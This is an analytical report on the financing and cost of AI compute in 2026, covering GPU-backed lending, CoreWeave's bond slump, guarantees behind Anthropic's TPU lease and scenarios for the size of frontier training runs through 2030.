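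Anthropic has released some data on how it divides its R&D compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that developers could publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that about 6% of this compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-led research and development during July 13–20. Much of that 12% presumably ran existing models as research assistants, so even some R&D compute is technically inference. These shares cover only one week and could be very different during a large training run.

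The evidence on final training runs comes mainly from OpenAI, where these runs used less than half of R&D compute in 2024. If the same was true of Anthropic, and two thirds of its $8.9 billion went to R&D, the final runs of all its models in the first half of 2026 cost less than $3 billion in total. Any single run would have cost less, though the total would include only part of the cost of a run that began in 2025 or continued into July.

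Published GPU-hours allow a much better estimate. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million H100 hours. At $2.35 an hour, the middle of the range for one-year contracts in spring 2024, that compute was worth about $72 million. This is much less than a frontier developer's annual compute bill because it covers only one model and excludes the experiments that came before it.

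## Who loses if the chips lose value, and can the borrowing continue?

Anthropic rents most of its chips from other companies, many of which borrow money to buy them. If the chips lose value faster than the owner repays the loan, someone takes a loss. Depending on the contracts, that could be the owner, its lenders, the tenant, or a supplier that guaranteed the payments.

| How the owner pays for the chips | Example | Who bears a fall in their value |
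| --- | --- | --- |
| Company cash | Microsoft buying its own GPUs | The company's shareholders |
| Loan secured on chips and customer contracts | Lambda's $1.0 billion loan | The owner first, then the lender |
| Loan repaid from a long lease | Anthropic's five-year TPU lease | The tenant, as long as it keeps paying |
| Loan with a tenant's guarantee | Meta's deal with Nebius | Mostly the guarantor |
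| Loan with a supplier's guarantee | Broadcom's support for Anthropic's TPUs | The supplier, if the tenant stops paying |

Lenders care about the customer at least as much as the chips. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a loan that the neocloud Lambda closed on October 1, 2026. Lambda pays a fixed 6.78%, and the rating agency Moody's rated the loan Baa1, an investment grade, because two customers with strong credit had already committed to rent the servers. Nebius similarly borrows on Meta's credit. Its chief revenue officer said in sponsored content published by The Information that Meta has promised to buy any GPU capacity in their deal that Nebius can't sell to others.

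### One loan, year by year

The advance rate is the share of the purchase price that a lender will lend. At 80%, the buyer of a $50,000 GPU borrows $40,000 and puts down $10,000. At 50%, it borrows $25,000 and puts down $25,000.

Suppose the buyer repays the loan in equal yearly payments over five years at 7% interest, close to Lambda's rate. The payments are about $9,760 a year on the larger loan and $6,100 on the smaller one. The table compares the remaining debt with the GPU's value if it depreciates at three different yearly rates. The 30% rate is close to estimates based on used A100s and the price of 16-bit computing, and the 40% rate is close to the fall in the price of low-precision computing.

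| End of year | Owed at 80% advance | Owed at 50% advance | Value, losing 15% a year | Value, losing 30% | Value, losing 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $33,000 | $20,700 | $42,500 | $35,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $25,600 | $16,000 | $36,100 | $24,500 | $18,000 |
| 3 | $17,600 | $11,000 | $30,700 | $17,200 | $10,800 |
| 4 | $9,100 | $5,700 | $26,100 | $12,000 | $6,500 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $22,200 | $8,400 | $3,900 |

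If the GPU loses 15% of its value a year, it is always worth much more than the debt. At 30%, its value roughly covers the larger loan but is about $1,100 short at the end of year two. At 40%, a lender that seized and sold the GPU at the end of year two would recover $18,000 of the $25,600 it was owed, a loss of 30%, and the owner would lose its whole stake. With the smaller loan, the GPU's value is never more than about $200 below the debt.

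A lender would probably recover less than these values. The $50,000 includes networking and a share of the building, which may be worth little to a buyer who wants only the servers. Selling thousands of GPUs at once would also push down the price.

But lenders expect to be repaid from rent, not from selling the chips. At 80% occupancy and with the running costs used earlier, the owner needs to rent out the GPU for at least $1.75 an hour to make the payments on the larger loan, or $1.23 for the smaller one. The one-year H100 contract price was $1.70 in October 2025, slightly too low for the larger loan, but had risen to $2.35 by March 2026.

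The contract may also be shorter than the loan. Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) notes more generally that the equipment, the contract and the debt can last for different lengths of time. With a three-year contract and a five-year loan at an 80% advance rate, the lender still has $17,600 at risk when the customer can leave.

Suppose instead that the customer goes bankrupt after two years and the next one pays only $1.40 an hour. The GPU then earns about $7,300 a year after running costs, $2,460 less than the yearly payment. The lender could sell the GPU or give the owner more time. If the rent held at $1.40, the owner could repay the remaining debt in full, with interest, in a little over four years instead of three.

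Some lenders have the right to run the chips themselves. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI from June 2025. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it out until the loan is repaid. McNulty argues that they might not want to, because a cluster's value depends on how well it is running and on the engineers who know how to run it. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows that the cluster could attract another customer, but that lease came during a shortage and with the original owner still in charge. A lender that took over the cluster in a glut would have neither advantage.

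### Have lenders cut their advance rates?

According to an unconfirmed claim from autumn 2026, lenders had cut advance rates on GPUs from 80% to 50%. Better-documented events from those months suggest the change was more uneven, so 50% is best treated as a scenario.

If lenders cut their advance rates (the share of the GPUs' cost they finance), neoclouds could buy far fewer GPUs. With $1 billion of its own money, a neocloud could buy 100,000 GPUs at an 80% advance rate but only 40,000 at 50%.

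Higher interest rates do less damage. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* discusses the Federal Reserve's September 2026 rate rise and investors' growing scepticism about GPU loans. On a $40,000 variable-rate loan, an extra percentage point adds $400 to the first year's interest, or about 6 cents per rented hour. A fixed-rate borrower, like Lambda, pays nothing extra until it needs a new loan.

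### CoreWeave in October

In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said its capacity was sold out (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). Two months later, investors were selling the company's shares and bonds. Reuters called the sell-off one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI build-out (*CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount*, 2026).

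CoreWeave issued bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield rises when its price falls. If a six-year bond pays 9.675% a year on its face value, buyers who require a 15% yield will pay only about 80 cents per dollar of face value. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) reported that bonds with low credit ratings yielded 8.41% on average that week, so most of the increase in CoreWeave's yield was specific to it or companies like it. Some of its bonds later yielded more than 16%, and its shares lost over 40% of their value in a month, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

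Wheatley attributes the slump to fears that rising interest rates had made money harder to raise. That is a bigger problem for CoreWeave than for most companies, because it has to keep raising money to deliver what it has already sold. Falling rents can't easily explain the slump, because it came when Ornn's B300 index was near its peak.

The table gives CoreWeave's finances for the third quarter of 2026, from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

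| Measure | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.66 billion |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt, September 30 | $46.9 billion |
| Backlog, September 30 | $132.5 billion |
| Capital spending planned for all of 2026 | $37–39 billion |

Interest took 23% of revenue and was four times operating income. But operating income understates the cash available to pay interest, because it comes after depreciation, which doesn't use up cash. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $128 million for April to June, and $1,510 million before depreciation and amortization. Depreciation and amortization were therefore about $1.4 billion, or 54% of revenue. If they took the same share of revenue in the third quarter, CoreWeave earned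 about $2.2 billion before deducting them, roughly 2.6 times its interest bill.

CoreWeave's profit also depends on the useful life it assumes. If it had depreciated all its assets over four years instead of six, its second-quarter charge would have been up to $700 million higher. At the full $700 million, its adjusted profit of $128 million would have become a loss of more than $500 million. The actual effect would be smaller because some of the depreciation is on longer-lived assets.

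CoreWeave's backlog is 2.8 times its debt, but the company has to borrow more to build some of the capacity in that backlog. The backlog's increase from $104 billion in June also came too early to show how customers reacted to the October slump. CoreWeave had already added more than $25 billion of new commitments early in the third quarter.

CoreWeave expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the following three months, and Intrator said that customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia would provide most of its capital in 2027. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, notes that customers had already begun paying in advance. These prepayments exceeded CoreWeave's operating cash flow for the quarter, and since prepayments normally count towards that figure, its operations would probably have used up cash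 without them.

CoreWeave's finance chief said the company wouldn't sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at these yields. It still planned to take out a loan backed by customer contracts, at 7–7.5% in early talks, about half the yield on its bonds. The lenders would have first claim on those contracts, while the bondholders depend on what is left over in the rest of the business. The rate is only slightly above what Lambda paid before the slump. Investors had become much more worried about CoreWeave itself than about loans backed by good customers, although the new loan was still only a plan in November.

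### Banks pass on the risk

Banks were also trying to reduce their exposure to AI debt. In September, Place (2026) warned in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?* that banks' losses could spread to the rest of the economy if AI infrastructure didn't pay off.

- In August, banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt on a Texas data center leased to Anthropic. Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*, writes that the debt had a junk rating despite Google's support for the project.
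- In November, ING and Société Générale were trying to sell up to $800 million of data-center debt, some of it tied to Oracle projects, according to Sing Tao Daily's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026).
- Later that month, JPMorgan and Citigroup looked for investors to take on part of the credit risk of AI loans that the banks would keep, as EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026) reported. For example, investors might agree to cover the first $100 million of losses on $1 billion of loans in return for a fee.

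These sales are weaker evidence of trouble than they appear, because banks often arrange large loans intending to sell them, and selling frees the banks to lend again. The Morgan Stanley group planned from the start to refinance its debt in the bond market. Selling the loans at a large discount would be a much clearer sign of distress.

The sales also don't show that banks expect chips to lose value quickly, because a lender to an unfinished data center can lose money from public opposition or tighter regulation even if every GPU keeps its value. Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Financial Times and others, says that public opposition was threatening to stop large projects. Sing Tao Daily mentions concern about tighter regulation after the US midterm elections.

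### How tight credit can raise rents

A GPU's rent depends on how many are available now, while its resale value depends on the rent buyers expect it to earn over the next few years. A lender worried about chip values in 2029 can therefore keep rents high in 2027 by refusing to finance more GPUs.

Tight credit also raises costs, though this matters much less than the fall in the number of GPUs a neocloud can buy. If shareholders want a 20% return and lenders want 7%, the average cost of capital is 9.6% when lenders fund 80% of a GPU's price and 13.5% when they fund 50%. For a $50,000 GPU that earns revenue for four years, the difference raises the cost of a rented hour from $2.59 to $2.78. The real increase would probably be smaller, because shareholders take less risk when a company borrows less and so would accept a lower return.

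Rents will rise only if fewer chips end up in service overall. If chip production is what limits supply, hyperscalers with cash can buy the chips that neoclouds can't afford. Hyperscalers would then own a larger share of the chips, but the total would be the same. Indebted owners might even push rents down for a while by renting out GPUs cheaply to raise cash.

The events of autumn 2026 don't show which effect was stronger. After CoreWeave's bonds slumped, B200 rents kept rising for about three weeks and then fell. But orders placed or cancelled in October couldn't have changed the number of working GPUs so soon. If tight credit reduced supply, the effect on rents would appear in 2027.

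### The $662 billion of leases

Hyperscalers can pay for chips with cash, but they rent many of the buildings. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, found that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised $969 billion in future lease payments by the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't started, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

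Companies record a lease as a liability only when it starts. David Gonzales, one of the Moody's analysts, told Fortune that the $662 billion is "yet to be on the balance sheet" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk*). The companies do disclose the amounts in footnotes. Most of the money is rent for data centers rather than debt on chips, and the tenants then have to fill those data centers with hardware.

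The total also leaves out some of what the companies may have to pay. AI tenants want short leases that match the life of their hardware, but a landlord can't recover the cost of a data center from four years of rent. The tenant may therefore offer a residual value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount.

Meta's deal for a data-center campus shows how large these guarantees can be. Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent over four years from 2029, and can renew for up to 20 years in total. It has also guaranteed the campus's value, starting at about $28 billion and declining over time. If Meta left after four years with the guaranteed value at $25 billion and the campus worth $15 billion, it would owe $10 billion on top of the rent.

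At the end of 2025, Meta had recorded no liability for the guarantee. Under US accounting rules, a company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a chance above 70%. The company records a payment under the guarantee only if it will probably leave and owe money. If the chance of renewal is 60%, Meta would record neither amount, although it will either renew and pay more rent or leave and risk a large bill.

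Tenants are most likely to leave when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when buildings designed for it would be worth less. The guarantee protects the landlord's lenders, but Meta could owe the most when its own AI business is doing badly.

### Who pays if Anthropic stops paying?

Anthropic's TPU lease has a longer chain of guarantees. Epoch AI explains that AI XPV Platform, a company created for the deal, borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the rent to repay the investors. The debt appears to cover nearly the whole purchase price, an advance rate well above 80%.

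Broadcom, which helps supply the systems, supports the $30 billion of senior debt. Of this, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest and $6 billion pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The remaining $4.5 billion of debt has no support from Broadcom, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom's reported maximum payment is $29 billion. The table shows who would lose in a sale if the full $34.5 billion were outstanding.

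| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior investors lose | Junior investors lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 billion | $0 | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $17 billion | $13 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $0 | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The full amount will probably never be outstanding at once, because investors release the money in about 16 stages and Anthropic starts repaying before the last racks arrive. But losses would still fall in the same order. The junior investors lose everything once the racks are worth less than the senior debt, and Broadcom absorbs almost all the remaining losses.

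Junior investors receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than holders of the $24 billion of senior debt. If they expected to lose everything in a default, this would compensate them for a yearly default risk of only about 2.5%. The risk could be higher if they expected to recover something, but they evidently didn't think Anthropic was likely to fail.

The data centers for these systems have a separate $15.2 billion of debt across five projects. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays rent to the project companies. If Fluidstack stops paying at one site, Lake Mariner, Google can either take over the lease and pay the missed rent or make a payment toward the debt. Until the buildings are finished, lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to complete them.

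All these promises depend heavily on one tenant, Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in June 2026 the company had customer contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, about 1% of its $900.9 billion in commitments.

The same slump would also hurt the guarantors. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay investors just as its AI chip sales were falling. Nvidia has a similar problem with its $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's data-center campus in Ohio. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter, so the guarantee equals about five months of profit at that rate, but most of that profit comes from companies building data centers. The guarantee also doesn't help a project get started. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*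 (2026) reports that it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way.

### Is financing the limit on frontier compute?

In August 2026, Epoch AI used Anthropic's deals to argue that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders still committed nearly $50 billion, much of it before annualized revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026. Epoch AI reasons that if investors would lend this much to support a small company, they should lend more to support a larger one, especially as they see earlier loans repaid.

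The neoclouds' executives might disagree. The sponsored article that quoted Nebius was titled "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". These companies have an interest in attracting capital, but both claims could be true, because a frontier developer with a supplier's guarantee can raise money that a neocloud can't.

Credit markets after August fit that distinction. Investors demanded 15% or more to hold CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, but lenders were discussing a contract-backed loan at about half that rate, and CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and kept building. Higher rates alone wouldn't have stopped Anthropic's TPU deal either, though a refusal to lend would be much more serious. The deal's yearly repayments would rise from about $8.2 billion at 6% interest to $8.5 billion at 7.5% and $10.3 billion at 15%, which is about a quarter more than at 6%.

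Guarantees are the weaker part of Epoch AI's argument. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier developers by the end of 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, that would take roughly $600–700 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the debt as in that deal, it could owe $500 billion or more before repayments. One successful deal for about a gigawatt is little evidence that a supplier could guarantee so much debt, or that investors would trust the guarantee. Nvidia's August plan to raise more than $500 billion with six financial firms would spread the risk more widely, but the agreements were only in principle.

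Anthropic's share sale is another test of whether investors will keep funding AI, because shareholders can't demand their money back if revenue disappoints. A month after CoreWeave's slump, Anthropic was still planning to raise $56–62.5 billion, more than all the debt Epoch AI identified. The money would help Anthropic prepay suppliers if more of them follow CoreWeave in asking for it, but investors may not pay the proposed share price.

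By early December, the evidence still supported Epoch AI's conclusion for the largest developers over the next year or so. The evidence was much weaker for neoclouds without strong customers, and for any plan that depends on the same few suppliers guaranteeing ten or twenty times as much debt.

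## How should this evidence change forecasts of training-run size?

The size of the training run that a given budget can buy follows from one formula:

training compute = (spending on the run ÷ price per GPU-hour) × chip speed × 3,600 seconds × model FLOP utilisation

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion renting B200s at $6.90 an hour, close to Silicon Data's index in mid-November 2026. That buys 290 million GPU-hours, or 121,000 GPUs for 100 days. A B200 can do 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, or 8.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. At 35% utilisation, each GPU does about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of training an hour, so the run uses about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

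Halving the rent doubles the result. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the $2 billion budget.

| Change | Training compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Rent of $3.45 (half) | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Rent of $4.25 (cost of owning a B200 for four years) | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Rent of $9.07 (Ornn's index, November 23) | 6.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Utilisation of 11% (the figure reported for xAI) | 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
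| 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The 8-bit row matters because major labs now widely train at that precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The rent is less certain than it looks because big labs mostly pay contract prices rather than an index price for small clusters.

### How large are the biggest runs?

Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI lists as known is for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Figures for larger runs are outside estimates. Nesov's forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

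A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, apparently also by Nesov, gives the calculation. It assumes that a company with one or two gigawatts of compute uses 300 megawatts for the run, enough for about 200,000 H100s. Three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilisation yields 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The run would take about 440 million H100-hours, which would have cost $0.7 billion at the one-year contract price in October 2025 and $1.0 billion at the March 2026 price.

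The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Nesov also thinks Mythos 5 probably took no more than four times the pretraining compute of Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's "speculative" figure for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and four times that is only 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

If Nesov's higher figure is right, the largest run grew about 2.6-fold in roughly a year. Training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this would be a marked slowdown. It came while the companies' total compute was growing faster than ever. One explanation, which Josh You of Epoch AI gives in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that the companies use a great deal of compute on experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a long run.

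### Spending, prices and world supply

The same formula works for growth rates. If utilisation doesn't change, a developer's compute grows by the factor by which its spending grows, divided by the factor by which the price of computing changes.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Price forecasts usually start from the 30% yearly fall that Zheng and colleagues found in the purchase price of 16-bit computing, from $92 per trillion FLOP per second for NVIDIA's V100 to $16 for the B200. At that rate, the same money buys 1.43 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. In 2026, though, rents rose, with B200 spot rents up 28% in six months.

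| Price of computing over the year | Compute growth if spending triples | Compute growth if spending quadruples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 30% | 4.3 times | 5.7 times |
| Stays the same | 3.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Rises 28% | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |

World supply is growing more slowly than most of these. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, of 3.3-fold yearly growth since 2022, covers all the chips in the world and includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is the better number for a forecast. It is also consistent with spending. The hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and each dollar buys 1.43 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, which together give yearly growth of 2.4 times.

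AI chip shipments showed no sign of a sudden stop in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### When the largest developers run out of room

If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, the developer's share of the total must grow by 60% a year. That can continue for a while because frontier developers use a smaller share of the world's compute than one might expect from their fame.

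Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million, for a total of 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by then. If installation takes a quarter, perhaps 16 million of these were working, and the five developers had about 38% of working compute, with OpenAI and Anthropic together having 18%. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were working and the shares rise to 51% and 24%. Much of the rest went to recommender systems, smaller AI companies and open-weight models.

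The time until a share *s* reaches a ceiling *c* depends on the two growth rates:

years = ln(*c* ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(developers' growth ÷ world growth)

The table applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from 18% at the end of 2025, with world compute growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly growth of their compute | Reach half the world's compute | Reach 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | Mid-2031 | Early 2034 |
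| 4 times | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 5.7 times | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

Epoch AI's illustration in May assumed that world compute would triple each year, and it showed the two companies reaching about 80% of it in five years. If world compute instead grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured, the two companies would get there in just over three years by growing fourfold annually. They will probably never reach the limit in the 80% column, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies also want chips and can pay for them. Even half would be a remarkable share for two companies, so fourfold growth looks hard to sustain much beyond 2028.

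OpenAI's plans already allow for somewhat slower growth. Its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, power draw will grow 2.5-fold a year. Zheng and colleagues find that the energy needed per operation falls by about 31% a year, so computing power would still grow about 3.6-fold a year.

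Once the largest developers can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as world supply. For it to keep quadrupling each year while hardware gets 30% cheaper, the world would have to spend 2.8 times as much on hardware each year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would reach nearly $8 trillion in 2029, in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion.

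Even for compute supply to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise 75% a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $9 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Unless AI transforms the economy by 2030, forecasts for that year should assume that supply growth slows as well.

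### Training runs don't have to keep pace with fleets

A company's largest training run can grow faster or slower than its fleet, depending on how many chips the company assigns to the run and for how long. According to Epoch AI, longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, probably in about 2027. A developer considering a longer run would do better to start later with improved methods. If training compute grew fivefold a year and longer runs supplied a third of that growth in logarithmic terms, the other sources alone would produce 2.9-fold growth a year.

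Training runs are currently smaller than physical capacity allows, evidently because developers find other uses for their chips more valuable. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million at the start of 2028. At 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could do 6.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 100 days, five times Nesov's estimate for the largest run of 2026.

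Rents affect training most directly through opportunity cost. A GPU-hour spent on training can't be used to serve customers or test ideas, and each hour is worth more when compute is scarce. A developer short of chips may therefore shrink its next big training run before it cuts anything else.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing 2.4-fold each year, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Nesov's figures imply a cost of $0.7–1.0 billion for the largest run of 2026, so this forecast looks about right. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI counted hardware depreciation and energy, while Nesov's estimate is based on market rental prices.

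Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, also from 2024, asked what would be technically possible. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and examined four limits:

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, with training spread over several US sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
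| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Training data | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

The estimates for power and chips have held up well. A run of that size would need about 6 gigawatts, and OpenAI expects to have more than that in 2027. The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run. That would be a modest fraction of the world's stock in 2030 if supply kept growing anywhere near its current pace.

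The weaker assumption is about how companies use their chips. The power estimate assumed that the leading company would have a third of all US AI capacity and could put 80% of that into one run, or 26% of the US total. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, and its final training runs probably used less than a quarter of that, or less than 3% of the world total. The 26% is a peak and the 3% is an average over a year, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. The largest run would have to triple every year from 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> in mid-2026 to reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2030.

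A year later, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extrapolated to training runs of about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP on clusters costing over $100 billion. Reaching that size requires training compute to grow 2.6-fold a year, close to the recent growth rate of chip supply.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) argued that bigger projects take longer, so investors wait longer to see whether the last one paid off. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost at once, but a data center takes one to two years to build, or two to three if it is very large, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. If so, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

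The slowdown hasn't come so far. Epoch AI started from a trend of OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year. In 2026 OpenAI planned to triple its spending, and Anthropic's grew even faster. This was possible partly because developers avoided the wait by renting data centers that others had already built, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. That works only while others have chips to give up, so longer lead times may start to slow growth when the largest developers run out of existing capacity to rent. Epoch AI also expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for a year or two because companies would give them a larger share of their compute. By Nesov's numbers, fleets instead grew faster than expected and training runs grew more slowly.

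The most detailed forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), supplied the numbers for AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The forecast can now be checked against later estimates, using OpenAI's figures for the leading company.

| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 0.9–1.0 million |
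| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | About $17 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion |
| Largest run, mid-2025 to early 2026 | 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> or less |

Dean predicted the quantity of compute almost exactly but underestimated its cost. Dean expected the full cost of an H100-equivalent to fall to $20,000 in 2026, but at the installed prices quoted for a GB200 rack, it was roughly $25,000–36,000.

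Dean's forecasts of run sizes were at least three times too high, apparently because of how they split compute within the company. Dean assumed that 40% would go to training runs and only 4–6% to research experiments in 2024–2026. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments and other research took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Dean had labelled the split a best guess and the supply part, which proved more accurate, an informed forecast.

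In this record, chip supply has been fairly predictable a year or two ahead, but the fraction that goes into a single run has been less predictable and caused most of the error in forecasts of run size.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios below describe the leading developer in 2030, whichever company that is. They start from a 2026 compute budget of $50 billion and an average price of about $2 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly the price OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. World compute averaged about 26 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if it grew 2.5-fold during the year.

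All three assume 8-bit training at 35% utilisation, and that the largest run uses 5–10% of the year's compute budget. The low end of that range is close to current practice. A three-month run on 300 megawatts uses 4–8% of a year's compute for a company with one or two gigawatts.

| Input | Shortage persists | Supply catches up | Credit contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly growth of world compute | 1.6–1.8 times | 1.8–2.1 times | 1.3–1.5 times |
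| Yearly fall in rent per unit of computing | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Rent per H100-equivalent hour in 2030 | $1.31 | $0.48 | $0.82 |
| Developer's compute budget in 2030 | $300–600 billion | $150–300 billion | $75–150 billion |
| Its share of world compute | 15–19% | 13–14% | 14–16% |
| Spending on the largest run | $15–60 billion | $7.5–30 billion | $4–15 billion |
| Largest run (FLOP) | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

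A persistent shortage would mean that demand for AI keeps growing quickly while factories, power and buildings limit supply. Developers would have plenty of revenue, but much of it would go to chip owners and makers.

If supply catches up, rents fall in line with the cost of hardware. The developer spends half as much as in the shortage and can still train a slightly larger model. Some neoclouds that bought chips at 2026 prices would lose money because developers would be paying them less rent.

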